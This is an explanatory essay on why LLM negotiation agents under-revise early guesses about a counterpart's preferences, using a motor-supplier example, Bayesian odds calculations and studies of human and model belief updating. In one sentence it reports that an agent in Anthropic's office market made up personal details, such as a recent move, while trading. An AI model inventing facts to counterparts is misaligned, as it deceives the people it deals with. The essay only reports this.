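# How AI agents fail to revise early inferences about the party on the other side of a long exchange

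## Agents, principals and the first guess about what the other side wants

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes actions towards a goal someone has given it. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define agents as autonomous software that pursues goals "on behalf of human principals", and they count negotiation among its tasks. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. When both sides of a deal send agents, each agent is its principal's representative. Its counterpart is the other representative and the principal behind it. The representatives take turns sending messages and offers until one accepts or time runs out. Each principal's preferences are private, so each representative has to infer what the other principal wants.

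An agent has to base its first guess about what the other side wants on very little, sometimes a single message. Later messages and offers may be evidence against that guess, and the agent may revise it or keep treating it as settled.

### Agents on both sides of a deal

Companies already use agents to negotiate purchases. Liang and Xu report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) that Walmart has deployed agents from the company Pactum for small purchase contracts across thousands of suppliers. The best source on a market with an agent on each side is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude interview 69 of its employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each interview took less than ten minutes. Each person's answers went into their agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model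 reads before anything else. Each person got a budget of $100, and the agents traded with one another in the company's chat software. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, for real goods that people then brought in and handed over. Once trading began, nobody stepped in and no agent checked a deal with its principal.

This was a friendly market among volunteers, and most of the exchanges Anthropic published are short haggles over the price of one item. Commercial contracts have more terms and take longer to negotiate, so agents have more to infer and more time to make a wrong inference.

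### What there is to infer

A common way to write down what a principal wants is a weighted sum. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, describe a party by a weight *w* for each issue, which expresses how much that issue matters relative to the others, and a function *v* that scores each option on the issue. The worth of a whole deal to that party is

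U = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

with one term for each issue. Below some value of U the principal would do better to walk away. *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020) calls this minimum acceptable utility the reservation value. There are also plain constraints, such as a budget, a factory shutdown or a deadline. A literature review, *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), gives the practical reasons for wanting to know such things: an agent that knows what the other side will accept can look for the acceptable offer that it likes best itself, and one that knows the other side's deadline can tell whether stalling will work.

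Agents have a further reason to infer the other side's priorities when a negotiation covers several issues. If the two principals care about different things, each can give way on what matters little to it and gain on what it values most. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of trade. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty, and each agent has private, randomly drawn weights for how much each term matters. Agents that received no information about the other side still identified its priorities better than chance from the conversation alone.

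Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to reason from them. A child who has it understands that a friend will look for a toy where the friend left it, even if someone has since moved it. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, cite an earlier scheme that makes theory of mind one of the three components of negotiation, along with understanding the context and producing coherent, strategically apt replies. Current agents may be weaker at this than their general competence suggests. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat one another as distinct, long-lived peers with their own goals.

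### The supplier example

A pump maker needs 500 electric motors, and its agent negotiates with the agent of a motor factory. They have to settle the price, between $90 and $110 a motor, and the delivery date, between 30 and 60 days from now. The supplier's agent opens at $110 and day 60, with a message saying that costs have gone up and the factory needs a good price above all. The buyer's agent asks for a lower price and an earlier date. Over its next four offers, the supplier's agent lowers its price to $108, $106, $104 and $102 but keeps the date at day 60.

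The buyer's agent cannot see the supplier's order book. The supplier's production lines are full for eight weeks, and an early delivery would mean interrupting another customer's job, so the supplier gives delivery a weight of 0.8 and price a weight of 0.2. The buyer, a pump maker, has enough motors in stock for two months, so it gives price 0.8 and delivery 0.2.

After the first message, the buyer's agent infers that the supplier cares most about price. This is a sensible inference at that point, but the next four offers fit it badly, because a supplier that cared most about price would rather have moved the date.

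### Two layers between a message and a wish

What the supplier's agent writes is only indirect evidence of what the supplier wants. The buyer's agent has to use those messages and offers to infer what the supplier's agent is trying to get, and then infer what its principal, the supplier, would want. Information can be lost at either step.

An agent may have an incomplete picture of its own principal. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to the office market, employees chatted with Claude about their reading for five minutes and then sent an agent to trade a book for them. Each employee and their agent also ranked ten books, and the two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and it may be. But even a counterpart that understood the agent perfectly would have learned only roughly what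 the person wanted. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because of what the agents did not know about their own participants, and much less because of how they traded.

The way an agent talks can also give the other side a wrong impression of its principal. Rowan, a participant in the earlier market, asked their agent to negotiate in the style of a cowboy down on his luck who would be much happier if he got the item. The agent told a seller that it had walked the dusty trails until its boots had holes in them, and bought a folding bicycle for $65. A counterpart that took the pleading at face value would have inferred that the buyer was desperate, when the agent was only following a style request. Another agent, in a discussion about a day out with a dog, made up personal details, including a recent move to a new home.

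The choice of model also affects how an agent bargains. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models, in which a buyer with private knowledge of demand bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. When models played against themselves under the same prompting, the buyer's share of the gains averaged 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. A supplier's apparent firmness on price may therefore be a trait of the model it uses. A principal can also have its agent bargain as though the principal were more or less patient than it is. The patience stated in the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design could explain.

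Opening offers seem to be especially poor evidence of what a principal wants. Ríos and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play 100 price negotiations against itself, varying the seller's private valuation from game to game. Opening prices clustered on a few round figures, especially 50, whatever the valuation. Yet they correlated closely with final prices, at about 0.78 and 0.91. An opening offer can therefore shape a deal while carrying little information about the principal.

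Even an agent's acceptance of a deal is imperfect evidence that its principal would find the terms acceptable. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest tier of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations. The problem seems to shrink with capability, as the rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the flagship models.

One response is to treat words and offers as separate kinds of evidence, as Konishi and colleagues do. In their six-party test with GPT-4.1, estimates from both sources had a lower mean squared error than estimates from offers alone (159 against 189), so the words added some information. The method assumes, as they acknowledge, that statements are "broadly truthful". In the supplier example, that assumption would give the opening message more credit than it deserves. An offer has the advantage that the other side can accept it, which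 makes a misleading offer riskier than a misleading remark. But offers, like words, come through the representative. The supplier's agent might hold the date at day 60 merely because its model haggles by moving prices. The four offers are therefore good evidence but not proof, and how far the buyer's agent should revise its estimate in response is a question of probability.

### How a language model carries an exchange forward

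A language model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, do not change while it negotiates. For each new turn, the software around the model combines the principal's instructions with the exchange so far, and the model rereads all of it and writes the next message. If the history outgrows the context window (the amount of text the model can read at once) or becomes too expensive to reread, the software may replace the earlier turns with a summary.

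At every turn, the model rereads the agent's own earlier messages along with the other side's. This can make an early guess hard to revise, although reading the first message and the fourth offer together would seem to make revision easy. If the buyer's agent wrote in its second message that it understood how much price mattered to the factory, and then based several counter-offers on that guess, the model rereads the guess at every turn.

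Some designers try to keep an agent's earlier guesses about its opponent out of its history. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) presents AgenticPay, a framework for trade between buyer and seller agents, in which each agent's private preferences are in its system prompt, outside the shared dialogue. The agent forms a picture of its opponent as part of its reasoning, but the software leaves that picture out of the history, so the agent has to assess the opponent again each turn from the public exchange. According to the paper, this improves negotiation. An old picture can still influence the agent, though, because the offers it made based on that picture remain in the public exchange.

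### The failure and its cost

An agent fails to revise an early inference when it concludes from the first few turns what the counterpart's principal wants, and keeps basing its own messages and offers on that conclusion after later messages and offers warrant a different one.

A wrong first guess does not count as this failure. The buyer's agent had good reason to read the opening message as it did. The definition also does not specify the cause. The agent may never have changed its view, or it may have changed it and gone on bargaining as before.

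In the example, a buyer's agent that sticks to its first reading will assume the supplier can easily move the delivery date. It will offer a higher price in exchange for earlier delivery, which is the reverse of the trade that would suit both sides. A principal's score for a deal is the share of the range it wins on each term, multiplied by that term's weight and added up, so its ideal deal scores 1. If the two agents settle in the middle, at $100 and day 45, each side scores 0.5. A contract at $92 and day 60 would have given the buyer 0.72 (nine tenths of the price range and nothing on the date) and the supplier 0.82. With the middle deal, the pump maker pays $4,000 more than it had to for an early delivery it did not need, and the factory has to disrupt its schedule because the buyer's agent made a mistake.

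Neither principal is likely to find out about the $92 contract. It never came up in the exchange, so they have nothing to compare the result with, and $100 at day 45 looks like an ordinary compromise. Liang and Xu point out that working procurement systems also subject their agents to approval rules, cost checks and human sign-off. These controls can catch a contract that loses money, but they would not catch this one.

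Anthropic's office market suggests that principals notice little even when they can compare outcomes. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel, and in two of them every participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of deals almost identically for the two models, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a seven-point scale where 4 was the even-handed middle. Of the 28 participants who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Anthropic was measuring the effect of a weaker model rather than a stale inference, but these participants could see the outcomes side by side, and their losses were in dollars. A trade that nobody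 proposed is harder to notice. A principal could look for one by reading the transcript, but with thousands of suppliers that would mean doing much of the work it had delegated.

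## When holding on to an early inference is a mistake

The buyer's agent first guessed that the supplier cares most about price. How far it should move from that guess depends on how strong the opening message was as evidence, compared with the four later offers. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for combining an old belief with new evidence, gives a way to weigh them.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

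Odds compare two hypotheses directly. If the odds are 4 to 1 that the supplier puts price first rather than delivery, then "price first" is four times as probable as "delivery first", and its probability is 4 out of 5, or 80%. In odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. To calculate it for a message, the agent estimates how often a price-first supplier and a delivery-first supplier would each send that message, then divides the first estimate by the second. An observation that is equally likely under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and should not change the agent's belief, however striking it is.

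Suppose the buyer's agent starts with even odds on whether the supplier puts price or delivery first, and representatives report their principal's priority correctly 80% of the time. A price-first supplier's agent will name price in 80% of cases, and a delivery-first supplier's agent will do so in 20%, so an opening message that names price moves the odds to 4 to 1 for price. Each later offer cuts the price and leaves the delivery date unchanged. If a delivery-first supplier is twice as likely as a price-first one to make such an offer, each offer halves the odds for price. Two offers bring the odds back to even, and four bring them to 1 to 4, which is a 20% probability that the supplier puts price first.

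An agent can revise its estimate in the right direction at every step and still not revise it enough. We can describe this by raising each offer's ratio to a power below 1, which gives the offer only part of its weight. At half weight, a ratio of 2 becomes the square root of 2, about 1.4. The table shows the probability of "price first" for three agents that interpret the opening message the same way and differ only in the weight they give the offers.

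| After | Full weight | Half weight | Quarter weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening message | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| First offer | 67% | 74% | 77% |
| Second offer | 50% | 67% | 74% |
| Third offer | 33% | 59% | 70% |
| Fourth offer | 20% | 50% | 67% |

The half-weight agent ends up undecided, and the quarter-weight agent still believes its first reading. Both are under-updating, even though they gave every offer some weight. That would be true even if the supplier did care most about price, because the standard is what the evidence warranted at the time, and an agent that clings to a guess can be right by luck.

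If the four offers had come first and the message last, the answer would still be 20%, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Experimenters can therefore test a model without knowing the correct ratios, by shuffling the same evidence and checking whether the final belief changes. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses this kind of test and finds that the same evidence moves some language models further when it comes first, though the effect is small in frontier models.

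Under-updating does not always lead to a bad offer. The contract at $92 and day 60 would give the buyer 0.72, against 0.5 for the deal in the middle. A delivery-first supplier should accept it, but a price-first supplier would score only 0.28 and should refuse. Suppose that after a refusal the two sides settle in the middle, and the delay lowers the buyer's score. An agent that gives "price first" a 67% probability should still try the offer if the delay would lower the score by less than 0.11. An agent that gives it 20% should try the offer if the loss would be less than 0.88. Early in the talks, when a refusal barely lowers the buyer's score, both agents should make the same offer. The difference in belief starts to matter when time is short and each refusal lowers the score a lot.

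### Preferences that come out slowly and preferences that change

The calculation so far assumes that the supplier had its preference from the start and that its offers gradually revealed it. But preferences can also change during an exchange. If another customer's order is filling the production lines and that customer cancels halfway through the talks, the supplier can deliver early at no cost and starts to care about price instead.

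How much weight early evidence deserves depends on whether the other party's preference can change. If the preference is fixed, the first message and the fifth should be weighted only by their quality. If it can change, the first message shows what the preference was at the time, so later evidence deserves more weight even if its quality is no better.

Take an exchange in which ten observations in a row each favour delivery by 2 to 1. A learner that assumes fixed preferences now has odds of 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If the evidence then turns and favours price by 2 to 1 each time, this learner needs ten contrary observations to get back to even odds. A second learner allows a 5% chance at every turn that the supplier's priority has switched. Before it weighs each new observation, it moves a twentieth of the probability on each side across to the other:

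p′ = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)

Here p is its probability for delivery after the last observation, and p′ is the probability it carries into the next observation. After ten consistent observations it is about 95% sure of delivery, and further consistent observations would hardly raise that. The first contrary observation lowers the probability to 83%, the second to 66% and the third to 47%, just below even odds. At that point the learner that assumes fixed preferences still has odds of 128 to 1 in favor of delivery.

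The second learner can do worse when the supplier's preference is fixed, because three misleading offers in a row can outweigh ten good ones. Suppose a delivery-first supplier makes an offer that looks price-first a third of the time. Any three of its offers will then all mislead about once in 27 cases, and the learner that assumes fixed preferences is right to keep its earlier inference when that happens.

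Whether holding on to an early inference about a preference is a mistake depends partly on how likely the preference was to change, so an agent needs some estimate of that likelihood. It can safely assume fixed preferences during a few minutes of haggling over a bicycle, but not during six weeks of contract talks. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* reports that models in which agents only exchange proposals usually assume preferences are static and fully known in advance, and it lists preferences that shift over time among the obstacles to wider use. It also notes that an opponent's bidding strategy may change during a negotiation. This makes changes in preference harder to detect, because a supplier's agent that starts to bargain differently may have changed tactics while its principal still wants the same things.

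### When later evidence deserves less weight

An agent does well to keep its first view when later evidence is weaker than it looks, as with a bluff. Suppose the supplier's agent writes, late in the talks, that delivery is what really matters to the factory. If the buyer's agent trusts this as much as it trusted the opening message, the ratio is 4 to 1 for delivery. But suppose the buyer's agent thinks there is an even chance that the supplier's agent is bluffing, naming price or delivery at random regardless of what its principal wants. A delivery-first supplier's agent would then write the sentence 65% of the time and a price-first one 35% of the time, so the ratio drops to just under 2 to 1. If the buyer's agent is certain of the bluff, the ratio is 1 and it should not change its view at all.

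The same doubt applies to the opening message. An agent that takes the first claim as sincere and all later ones as tactics, without any reason to treat them differently, is protecting its guess. Bluffing with offers is also risky. A price-first supplier that lowered its offers from $110 to $102 to disguise its priorities would risk 0.32 of its score, while a delivery-first supplier making the same cuts would risk 0.08. Some resistance to being led is still reasonable because a counterpart can exploit an agent whose behaviour it can predict, as *The current state of automated negotiation theory* notes.

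Concessions made under a deadline are easy to misread. Suppose the supplier's agent has instructions to close by Friday and drops its price to $96 on Thursday. A supplier in that position has to give something up whatever it cares about, so the size of the cut reveals little about its priorities. *Misperceiving negotiation counterparts* reports that bargaining positions largely determine how negotiators behave, but that each side explains the other's behaviour mainly by personality, partly because it knows too little about the other's situation.

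Which term the supplier chooses to give up is better evidence, even under a deadline. A common model of time pressure multiplies the value of every deal by a discount factor that shrinks over time. Deals closed at the same moment are discounted equally, so the pressure makes the supplier more eager to settle without changing which term it would rather give up. If the supplier cuts the price on the last day and still refuses to move the date, the buyer's agent has good reason to revise its early inference.

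Repeated offers are harder to deal with. The worked example multiplied four ratios of 2 to 1, which is correct only if each offer adds new evidence. The supplier's agent may instead have settled on a routine at the start, taking $2 off each time and never changing the date. Once the buyer's agent has seen the first such offer, the next three are predictable and add no evidence. The four offers then count as a single ratio of 2 to 1. The odds for price, which started at 4 to 1, fall only to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

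The quarter-weight agent ended up at the same 67%. An observer who sees only that figure cannot tell whether the agent is clinging to its guess or has correctly treated four similar offers as one piece of evidence. This is a serious problem for the definition when language models negotiate with each other, because a model's haggling habits can affect every offer it makes. Experimenters can avoid this problem by drawing each piece of evidence separately from a random process with known probabilities.

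Repetition can also keep an agent from revising a wrong inference. If the supplier's agent began each of its four offers with the same line about needing a good price, it would still be only one piece of evidence. An agent that counted every repeat as a new 4 to 1 message would reach 1,024 to 1 for price from the words alone. Even after giving full weight to the offers, it would be 98% sure of the wrong answer.

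A representative may also have misread its own principal. If the supplier's agent misunderstood the factory at the outset, that misunderstanding affects everything it writes and offers. Suppose representatives understand their principals correctly 80% of the time, and the buyer's agent started with even odds that the factory wanted a late date. Even if it became certain that the supplier's agent was bargaining for a late date, it should be only 80% sure that the factory wanted one, and further offers from the same representative should not make it more confident. The buyer's agent should therefore keep some of its old belief about the factory but fully revise its belief about the representative, because the representative decides which offers to accept. An experiment has to specify which of these beliefs it scores.

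The last hard case is a hypothesis that the agent never considered. The factory may be short of cash and want payment in advance most of all, a term nobody has raised. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses the agent already has. If each offer had a 20% chance under "delivery first" and a 10% chance under "price first", the ratio is still 2 to 1, and the agent becomes 80% sure of delivery although neither hypothesis explains the offers well. A third hypothesis under which each offer had a 60% chance would gain on "delivery first" threefold with every offer, or 81-fold over the four, enough to overtake it even if the agent had initially thought the third hypothesis 20 times less likely. But the agent has to think of that hypothesis first, and its best clue that one is missing is that all the hypotheses it has keep predicting the offers badly.

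Moving slowly may be an advantage in this situation. Bervoets, Faure and Renou analyse a learner whose candidate explanations may all be wrong, in a framework that goes back to Berk's work of 1966. Their "conservative" learner goes only part of the way to the belief that Bayes' rule recommends:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update

With γ at one half, the first offer would lower the buyer's agent's confidence in "price first" from 80% to 73%, whereas the full rule would lower it to 67%. They identify a way that such partial updating can benefit the learner. An agent with good reason to distrust its whole list should therefore not rush to the best item on it, although "price first" is still as wrong as before.

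### Opening numbers and pressure

An opening number can pull an agent's offers towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If the pump maker's agent pays $104 because the talks began at $110, but would have paid $98 if they had begun at $104, the opening price has influenced it. The agent may still have understood that the factory cared about delivery. Another agent might ignore the $110 but still wrongly assume that the factory cared most about price. Experimenters can separate anchoring from mistaken beliefs by changing the opening price while keeping the message about priorities the same, and then doing the reverse. The close link that Ríos and colleagues found between opening and final prices could come from anchoring, without any mistaken belief about what the other principal wanted.

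An agent can also make nearly the opposite mistake and give up a sound inference under pressure. Suppose the supplier's agent insists more and more firmly that $110 is final, and the buyer's agent drops its well-founded view that the price can move. The insistence adds little or no evidence, so the buyer's agent should have kept roughly the same belief. A test that counted every change of mind as a success would reward this mistake, and a remedy that merely made agents quicker to abandon their conclusions would encourage it. A fair test therefore needs some exchanges in which the agent should keep its early inference.

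### How people revise a first impression

People often form their first guess about the other party before the exchange starts. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found in two studies that most negotiators expect the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) calls this the "fixed-pie error". A pump maker that cared most about price would assume that the factory did too, the same wrong guess that the buyer's agent drew from the opening message.

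Negotiators did most of their learning about the other side within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. Many never noticed interests that they fully shared with the other party. In one experiment, described by the newsletter Negotiation in *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2003), 39% of pairs failed to agree on the outcome that both sides preferred on at least one of two issues. Even negotiators who did agree on it often thought they had beaten the other side.

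In a second paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), Thompson and Hastie tracked negotiators' beliefs through ratings and comments made aloud as they bargained. Biases that appeared during the first five minutes predicted the outcome, but those held before the talks were unrelated to it. A wrong starting point therefore seems to do little harm if it is corrected quickly. These are correlations, and people who bargain well may also be quicker to read the other side, so the results do not establish how much harm a delay in correction causes by itself. They also concern an assumption people held before the talks, whereas the agent's inference rests on a message it received.

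People may also discount evidence that would correct them. Thompson and Loewenstein, citing earlier research, note that negotiators devalue an opponent's concessions but view the same concessions positively when their own side makes them. In the supplier example, this would mean giving the four price cuts too little weight.

But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people update too much on weak signals and too little on strong ones, as Machavariani recounts in a thesis that builds on their model. They found this pattern in laboratory experiments, a basketball prediction task, and betting and financial markets. A person acting as the buyer might therefore overreact to a single 2 to 1 offer and underreact to much stronger evidence, such as seeing the factory's order book.

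In Solomon Asch's 1946 experiments, summarised in *On Psychology of AI* (2025), participants read a list of words describing a person, ordered from favourable to unfavourable or the reverse. The earlier words had more influence on their impression. This effect, called primacy, depends on how people have to respond. *Number averaging behavior* (1970) cites experiments in which the latest words had more influence, an effect called recency, when participants had to rate the person after every word or just say each word aloud.

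Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed an explanation for such reversals in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a current belief, the anchor, and adjusts it as evidence arrives. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, describe the central assumption: the larger the anchor, the more the same piece of contrary evidence reduces it. In a simplified form, with belief and strength of evidence both between 0 and 1, the two adjustments are:

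after contrary evidence: new belief = old belief − old belief × strength

after supporting evidence: new belief = old belief + (1 − old belief) × strength

Suppose a belief starts at 0.5 and there is one supporting item and one contrary item, each with strength 0.5. If the supporting item comes first, the belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the contrary item comes first, the belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The later item has more effect in both cases, whereas under Bayes' rule two equal and opposite items would leave the belief at 0.5.

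The model predicts this recency effect when people revise their judgment after each item and the evidence is mixed. It predicts primacy when they judge only once, at the end of a short series of simple items, because the first item sets the anchor and the remaining items adjust it together. The prediction also depends on the length of the series and the complexity of the items.

Tests of the step-by-step prediction have mostly supported it. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) tested an earlier version of the model on auditors, whose work is largely weighing evidence as it comes in. Order mattered when the evidence was mixed and the auditors responded item by item, but not when all the evidence pointed the same way. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) also found recency with mixed evidence, and the effect was larger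 when the items differed more in value. Training meant to help participants understand the task did not remove it.

But averages can hide differences between people. In a recent working paper, Sarnoff finds that order matters for only a quarter to a third of participants, who overreact to the latest signal when it conflicts with what they already believe. Timing may also matter. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* reviews experiments in which recency is typical when people judge soon after the last item, but turns into primacy after a long enough delay.

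It is hard to say which of these conditions an AI agent resembles. It answers at every turn, like the auditors who responded item by item, so it should give too much weight to the latest offer. But a language model also rereads the whole exchange before each answer, which is more like judging once at the end, when people usually give more weight to early information. The first findings on models do not settle the question. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models discount weak later evidence when it contradicts stronger earlier signals. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) finds that models are reliable on what someone believes now but much worse at recalling what that person believed before.

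## Updating too little as the exchange goes on

Experimenters can test whether a model gives late evidence enough weight only if they know how strong that evidence is. In real negotiations they don't, since nobody knows how often a supplier that puts delivery first would hold the date at day 60. Researchers therefore use card games, coin flips and lists of flights, where they can calculate, or at least estimate, the correct Bayesian update after every turn.

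### Measuring an update

The main measure is the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* It works with the logarithm of the odds, because logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is a doubling of the odds. Even odds are 0, odds of 8 to 1 are 3, and odds of 1 to 2 are −1. Each new piece of evidence gives two numbers:

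observed change = log-odds after the evidence − log-odds before it

predicted change = logarithm of the likelihood ratio

For an agent that follows Bayes' rule exactly, the observed and predicted changes are always equal. The coefficient is the correlation between them over many pieces of evidence. It is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it can be perfect even when every update is half the size it should be. To detect this, we also need the slope of the best-fit line for observed changes plotted against predicted ones. The table shows three offers from a supplier and the changes in two imperfect agents' log-odds for "delivery first".

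| Offer | Bayes' rule | Half-weight agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 for delivery | +3 | +1.5 | +2 |
| 2 to 1 for delivery | +1 | +0.5 | +5 |
| 2 to 1 for price | −1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Correlation | | 1 | 0.57 |
| Slope | | 0.5 | 1 |

The half-weight agent updates too little even though its coefficient is perfect. The erratic agent has the right slope, but its reaction to any single offer is unreliable.

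Imran and colleagues found that both the correlation and the slope were below 1 in real models. They tested models trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants, the largest with about 15 billion weights. In one item, the model reads that a speaker likes authors who are "social observers". The test compares the probabilities the model gives to Jane Austen and William Shakespeare as the speaker's favourite before and after it reads this. Across the ten models they list, the correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.74, but the slopes only from 0.30 to 0.48. Larger models generally did better on both. The slopes were lower when the text giving the evidence was itself improbable, so the measurement method may explain part of the shortfall.

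An agent with a low slope can still abandon a wrong first guess. Suppose the buyer's agent gave quarter weight to everything, including the supplier's opening message. After the four offers, it would put the probability of "price first" at 41%, which is far above the 20% that the evidence warrants, but the agent would have changed its mind. The agent in the earlier table that stayed at 67% gave the opening message full weight and discounted only what came later. Studies of early inferences therefore need to measure the slope turn by turn to see whether it falls during the exchange.

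### Beliefs about an opponent in three games

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three models with public weights (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) play three games, each with something hidden to infer. The number before each "B" is the model's number of weights in billions.

In the first game, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same moment and receive points from a table, or matrix, of payoffs. The opponent is one of two types, and the model has to work out which from past moves. In one prompt, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second 63%. The second game is a simplified poker with three players, a deck of 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting, where the hidden fact is an opponent's card. The third is The Chameleon, a party game in which everyone except one player knows a secret word. Each player gives a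 one-word clue, and those who know the word try to identify the player who is bluffing.

Sobotka and colleagues measured the models' beliefs by asking each model directly and by using linear probes on its internal state, the long list of numbers inside the model just before it answers. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers. They fit the weights on one set of games so that the sum predicted a hidden fact, such as the opponent's type, and then tested the prediction on other games. If such a simple formula recovers the opponent's type, the information is present in a form that the rest of the model could easily use.

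The probe might be inferring the opponent's type itself. To check this, the researchers fitted the same kind of formula directly to the moves and payoffs stated in the prompt. That formula stayed near chance on the opponent's type, while the probe of Llama's internal state did well. Llama had evidently worked out something about the opponent that could not be read directly from the prompt.

These internal beliefs were more accurate than the verbal answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder method to read the internal state. An agent may therefore have picked up more about its counterpart than it says.

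Accuracy fell as the inference needed more steps. When the model only had to match the opponent's record to one of two stated strategies, the larger models' beliefs were right more than 75% of the time. When each type of opponent played differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. When the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, and the model had to work out how that type would play, accuracy was sometimes close to chance. Negotiation resembles this last version, because nobody tells the buyer's agent how often a delivery-first supplier cuts its price, and the agent has to work that out from what such a supplier would want.

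The updating results are the most direct evidence that agents revise their beliefs too little in a long exchange. In the early rounds, the internal beliefs changed largely in line with Bayes' rule, more so than the verbal beliefs did. Coherence then declined for both. For the internal beliefs, the coefficient was below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in the other two. Llama's slope in the matrix games started at about 1 and then fell below it, so its later errors came more from updating too little than from updating in the wrong direction. Updates also shrank in the other games and models.

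The declines in the correlation coefficient and the slope may partly reflect the same change, because the correlation also falls if a model's updates shrink while the random noise in its measured beliefs stays the same. The matrix games give the most reliable figures because the prompt states how often each type plays A, so the predicted change can be calculated exactly. In poker and The Chameleon, the researchers had to estimate this change from the probabilities that the opponent's model gave to its moves under each possible card or identity.

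The prompts in the matrix games were short lists of moves, far below the limit of a context window, and they contained no earlier guess by the model about its opponent. Two common explanations, context length and a model's tendency to stick to its own earlier statements, therefore do not fit these games.

A possible explanation is that the models track how often the opponent plays A but not how much evidence has accumulated. With the two types above, each A multiplies the odds for the second type by 2.25, whether it comes in round 2 or round 14. Three As in four rounds give odds of about 6 to 1, while twelve As in sixteen rounds give more than 1,100 to 1, although the share of As is 75% in both cases. A model that used only the share would assign the same odds both times, and its updates would shrink as the game went on, because one more move hardly changes a share calculated from fifteen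 moves. An experimenter could test this conjecture by comparing histories of different lengths with the same share of As.

Reacting less to later evidence does little harm if an agent is already 99% sure of the right answer, but a lot if the first few moves pointed the wrong way. Sobotka and colleagues averaged over all their games without separating out those with a misleading start, so their results establish that reactions weaken but not how often a model gets stuck with a wrong belief.

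The researchers also trained probes on Llama's internal state in round 15 of the matrix games to recover each of the opponent's earlier moves. The probes recovered the first and latest moves most easily, almost perfectly after about 20 passes through the training data, and had the most difficulty with moves in the middle. The opponent's first move also accounted for more of the variation in the internal state than the opponent's type did. This looks like primacy and recency together. But a move that is easy to recover may not have much effect on what the model concludes, and the researchers caution that variation of this kind does not establish influence.

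The decline also appeared when the matrix game became a story about two chief executives choosing business strategies, and when the chameleon became a corporate spy among four analysts.

Sobotka and colleagues also found too little updating in commercial models when they ran the matrix games with GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They could measure only these models' verbal beliefs. The coefficient and the slope both fell over the rounds, but more slowly for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in a scratchpad before answering. These two models also did better, not worse, when the types differed by red and blue rounds, apparently because they could work through the additional evidence step by step. Written reasoning therefore seems to reduce the problem but not remove it.

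### When models move too far

Other experiments have found the opposite error. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 3 and 70 billion weights. In the simplest task, the model sees 100 flips of a biased coin, one per turn, and predicts the next flip each time. The researchers take the probability it gives to heads as its estimate of the bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct estimate is

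(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

so six heads in eight flips should give 70%. The smaller models stayed too close to 50%. The larger ones often went too far, towards 0% or 100%, on coins that landed heads 25% or 75% of the time.

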